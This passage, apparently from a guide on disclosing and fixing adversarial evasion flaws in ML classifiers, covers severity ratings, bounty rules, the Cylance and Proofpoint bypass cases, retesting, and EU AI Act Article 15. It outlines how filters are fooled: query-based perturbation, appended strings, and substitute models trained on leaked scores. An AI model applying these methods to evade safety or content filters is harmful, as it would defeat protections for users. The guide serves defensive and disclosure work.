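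A manager might shorten this to "Sellers can get a third of banned goods past the filter, but the other two-thirds are safe." Both claims are too strong. Most sellers would lose their accounts long before the attack succeeded, and the other photographs were tested against only two attacks. The summary also generalizes from the test sample to everything sellers upload.

A correct version is longer: "Our attack got 312 of 960 photographs past version 7.3, using an account exempt from suspension, up to 5,000 queries per photograph, and changes of at most 8/255. A better attack might get more past it."

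### Arguing for a severity

The severity of a finding depends on how much effort the attack takes and what happens after the classifier gives a wrong answer. In the specimen, an average successful attack took 1,000 queries. If the filter flagged 60% of them and a seller lost an account after every ten flags, getting one photograph through would use up about 60 accounts. Few people would go to that trouble to sell fireworks, but someone selling guns might.

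Other parts of the system may also catch what the classifier misses. PromptRiskDB, which republishes records of attacks on AI systems, describes phishing pages that fooled a detector's model for recognising imitated brands, but the detector's other components still identified the pages. An evaluator who tests only one model should check which components come after it before calling the finding severe.

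Evasion attacks fit awkwardly into vendors' rules for rating flaws. Microsoft's November 2024 severity table for AI systems covers input perturbation, which includes adversarial examples. Microsoft rates such a flaw as critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and as important if the user has to click on something first. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft treats the flaw as a content issue and assesses it separately. A classifier's failure to detect a banned knife in a photograph would probably fall into this group, however high the attack's success rate.

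Google's rules suit security filters better. Google (2023) included adversarial perturbation in its criteria for AI bug reports, and the March 2025 version of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* kept the entry. A finding is in scope if an attacker can reliably make a security control misclassify something and can exploit the error. A malware scanner is clearly a security control, but a filter for banned goods is less clearly one, so a tester reporting a flaw in such a filter under these rules should explain what harm the filter prevents.

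In October 2025 Google set up a separate reward programme for AI. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google's security managers admitted the scope of the earlier rewards hadn't always been clear. The new programme has eight categories, and SecurityWeek reports rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in Google's main products. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* names six of the categories, including model theft and phishing but not evasion. A tester with an evasion finding should therefore ask Google where it belongs before relying on the 2025 programme.

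### Choosing a route

An employee who finds the weakness can open an internal ticket, which is fast and lets the developer attach logs and scores that an outsider never sees. But the developer must prioritize the ticket against all its other tasks, so the ticket needs a named owner and a retest date.

An outside evaluator hired by the developer delivers a report under contract, as in the marketplace example. The contract should state who may publish the results and whether the price includes a retest. Readers should know about the contract, because the developer chose the evaluator and may have narrowed the scope of the test.

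A bug bounty pays outsiders for flaws covered by its published rules. Those rules may exclude evasion attacks, so the tester has to read them before sending any queries. Bounties work best when two people who find the same flaw can tell that it is the same. This is difficult when they have found different images that fool one classifier.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. A coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can help if the developer doesn't reply or the flaw affects several companies. The parties should agree on a publication date early, because retraining and retesting a classifier can take much longer than correcting a line of code.

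Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 authors to improve these routes for general-purpose AI. The proposal includes a standard form for recording the system, the time, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. Reports of flaws in a model's outputs would also include figures on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. The success rate and interval in the specimen serve the same purpose for a classifier.

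The proposal also asks developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules of testing. It would create a central body to pass each report to every affected company. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), Longpre describes the alternatives at the time as a private email that might lead nowhere or public shaming on social media.

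Longpre and colleagues have built part of the proposal as software, called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and produces one machine-readable report that the user can download or send to several recipients. This could save a lot of work, as the existing forms have 7 to 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems surveyed accept anonymous reports.

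Adoption of FLARE-AI is still at an early stage. In July, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) described it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare submissions for regulators. For a single company's image filter, reporting directly to that company is simpler, though FLARE-AI's form is a useful checklist.

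### How developers responded to earlier reports

Two findings about security products, neither involving a boundary attack, show how differently a disclosure can go. Both case studies come from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, according to their entries in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID).

In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber announced a way around Cylance's antivirus software, which used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. Skylight had studied the engine and noticed that it was strongly biased towards files resembling a particular game. Adding a list of text strings to the end of a malicious file was enough to change the verdict. An attacker could reuse the same strings on many files, whereas a boundary attack has to search for a new change each time.

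Skylight and Cylance disagreed about how often the bypass worked. In a passage that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Skylight reports success on all of the ten leading malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a success rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's internal tests. With 384 files, the sampling error in Skylight's rate is only about three percentage points either way, so the companies probably used different files or counted success differently. Testing the same files with the same criterion would have settled the disagreement.

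Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July, the day Skylight published it, and released a patch on 21 July. Dark Reading's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* accepted that Skylight had a point but called its disclosure completely irresponsible. The criticism is reasonable, since attackers could use the method before customers had any protection. But publication may explain why the patch took only three days.

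The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance said the problem was fully fixed. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular strings but thought the remaining features almost certainly still allowed similar attacks. It based this on how neural networks fail in other fields rather than on a test of the patched product, so the disagreement was not resolved.

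Proofpoint's email filter wrote spam scores into message headers, where outsiders could sometimes read them. In a transfer attack, researchers collected the scores, trained a substitute classifier on them to copy the filter's, and used the substitute to learn which words earned an email a better score. They presented the attack at a security conference in 2019, and the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* lists the vulnerability under a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known software vulnerability.

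Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that all versions of its Email Protection product were affected but disputed how serious the flaw was. The company said the leaked score was an interim value that didn't block spam directly, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a newer engine. It advised customers to reject mail to invalid addresses earlier, so that bounced messages would no longer carry the scores back to the sender. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers. Both steps hide the scores from attackers without changing the classifier.

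Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities. It counted the leaked scores as a small loss of confidentiality and found no loss of integrity, so spam reaching an inbox because of a wrong classification did not raise the rating.

In March 2020, CERT/CC warned in note VU#425163 that an attacker who can influence the inputs of a classifier trained by gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, can force the classifier to make mistakes. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It notified no vendors, because the note describes a weakness of the method and not of any product. The note shows a CVSS score of zero, but the fields used to calculate it are blank, so the zero doesn't mean CERT/CC considered the weakness harmless.

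### One weakness or 312 bugs?

Software companies designed their reporting systems for flaws that are either present or fixed. A programmer corrects the faulty line, a test confirms that the old attack no longer works, and someone closes the ticket. The marketplace finding, however, is a rate, and no edit to the filter will bring it to zero. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) similarly notes that AI flaws often involve probabilistic systems, which makes the flaws harder to classify, report and repair.

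If the developer opened a separate ticket for each of the 312 images, it could close them all in an afternoon by adding the images to a blocklist, but the next attack would find others. It could never close a single ticket called "the filter can be fooled", because nearly every image classifier can be fooled.

The ordinary ticket system is still useful, but its rule for closing tickets needs to change. It gives the finding an owner, a version number and a deadline, and it keeps a record for the next team. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy, and the marketplace weakness easily fits that definition.

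A workable rule for closing the ticket needs a test and a target. The marketplace could retest on new photographs, using the same limits and an attack that takes the fix into account, and close the ticket if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 15%. It would reopen the ticket if a later version failed the test. The 15% target is a business decision that the evaluator can inform but shouldn't make alone.

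The same difficulty affects words such as "reliably" in Google's rules. The attack works on only about a third of the photographs, which doesn't sound reliable, but 309 of the 312 images that passed did so again on the last day. A report should give both figures, because a seller who needs just one listing cares mostly about the second.

Bounty programmes also have to decide what counts as a duplicate. Paying for a substantial rise in the success rate under fixed limits would be fairer than rejecting every report of a kind of mistake the company already knows the filter makes. If a second tester finds a new attack that succeeds on 60% of the photographs, for example, that result changes the severity and might call for a different fix.

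### Fixes and their costs

Adversarial training adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. According to CERT/CC's 2020 note, it is the only well-tested defence for a model that must face hostile inputs, though it gives no guarantee. CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* describes a system that uses this approach, generating modified versions of known malware and training the company's detectors on them.

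If the developer runs a ten-step gradient attack on every training image, the method takes about 11 gradient calculations per image instead of one. Accuracy on unaltered images may also fall, as it did by about ten points in the comparison by Eykholt and colleagues. If the marketplace filter lost as much, about 100 more of the 1,000 test photographs would pass without any attack, which would benefit every dishonest seller.

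Input checks take less work. The marketplace could blur or compress each photograph before classifying it, or look for noise patterns that cameras don't produce. CERT/CC warns that such preprocessing stops working once the attacker knows about it, and the JPEG defence that Uesato and colleagues broke is an example. A check can still stop attackers who use ready-made software, but the developer shouldn't report this protection as robustness.

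Human review suits attacks that stop just past the decision boundary. The marketplace could send moderators the photographs that score slightly below the threshold. If 0.5% of a million daily uploads fell in this range and each took 20 seconds to check, moderators would have 5,000 photographs to review a day. That is about 28 hours of work, or four moderators working seven hours each. An attack that continued to a lower score would avoid review, but it would need more queries.

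The simplest fix in the specimen is to enforce account suspensions, because only 11 of the 312 successes came before the tenth flagged upload. But if the filter wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless photographs, an honest shop that uploads 5,000 of them will collect about ten flags. A person should therefore review large accounts before suspending them, or the flag limit should depend on how many photographs the seller uploads.

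These measures work better together than alone. Security engineers call this defence in depth, and CERT/CC recommends it to both developers and customers. For the marketplace, a sensible order would be to enforce suspensions within days, add a review queue within weeks, and retrain the filter while those protections are in place.

### Testing the fix

A developer who receives 312 altered images will naturally train the new filter on them. The filter may then flag all 312 and still miss similar images, so testing it on them again is only a first check. The evaluator also needs photographs that the developer hasn't seen, collected in the same way as the first set, and should use them to run the attack on both versions of the filter.

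The evaluator also needs an adaptive attack based on the developer's description of the fix, because a fix often blocks one search method without moving the decision boundary much. A hypothetical retest on 1,000 new photographs illustrates how much difference the adaptive attack can make.

| Measurement | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier altered images that still pass | 309 of 312 | 6 of 312 |
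| New photographs caught unaltered | 958 | 941 |
| Original attack succeeds | 318 (33.2%) | 113 (12.0%) |
| Original or adaptive attack succeeds | 330 (34.4%) | 254 (27.0%) |
| Robust accuracy, original attack only | 64.0% | 82.8% |
| Robust accuracy, both attacks | 62.8% | 68.7% |

The ticket would stay open under the 15% rule, although the problem looks solved on the saved images. Robust accuracy improves by 18.8 percentage points when measured with the original attack, but by only 5.9 with the adaptive attack. The new filter also misses 17 more unaltered photographs.

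The retest should also include a sample of harmless uploads. A developer can make any filter harder to fool by flagging more of everything, and a test on banned goods alone would show the improvement but not the increase in harmless uploads flagged by mistake.

The developer should repeat a smaller version of the test whenever the filter changes. Cylance itself argued that AI models need periodic retraining, and each retraining can undo an earlier fix. Running the same attack each time on a few hundred photographs is enough to detect a large loss of robustness.

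### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union will legally require some systems to be robust to adversarial examples. Article 15 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. The European Commission's *Article 15* page, as worded before the Act was amended in July 2026, says that these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it.

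The article mentions adversarial examples by name and says that providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use inputs designed to make the model err. The wording covers monitoring and repair as well as the model, so a provider could rely partly on account limits or human review.

Article 15 sets no maximum success rate, perturbation limit or query budget. It calls on the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the technical standards that will add detail to them. Until those standards exist, a provider can't show compliance by quoting a number, but it can explain what it tested, why it chose its test limits and what it did about the failures. A report like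 the specimen would record most of that.

The duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Under the European Union's current dates, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

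Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The marketplace filter is probably not high-risk, since screening listings for banned goods doesn't match the uses in Annex III. A classifier that decides whether people get loans, like the one in the earlier example, would generally be high-risk, but a lender that had it running before December 2027 and didn't change its design could stay outside Article 15.
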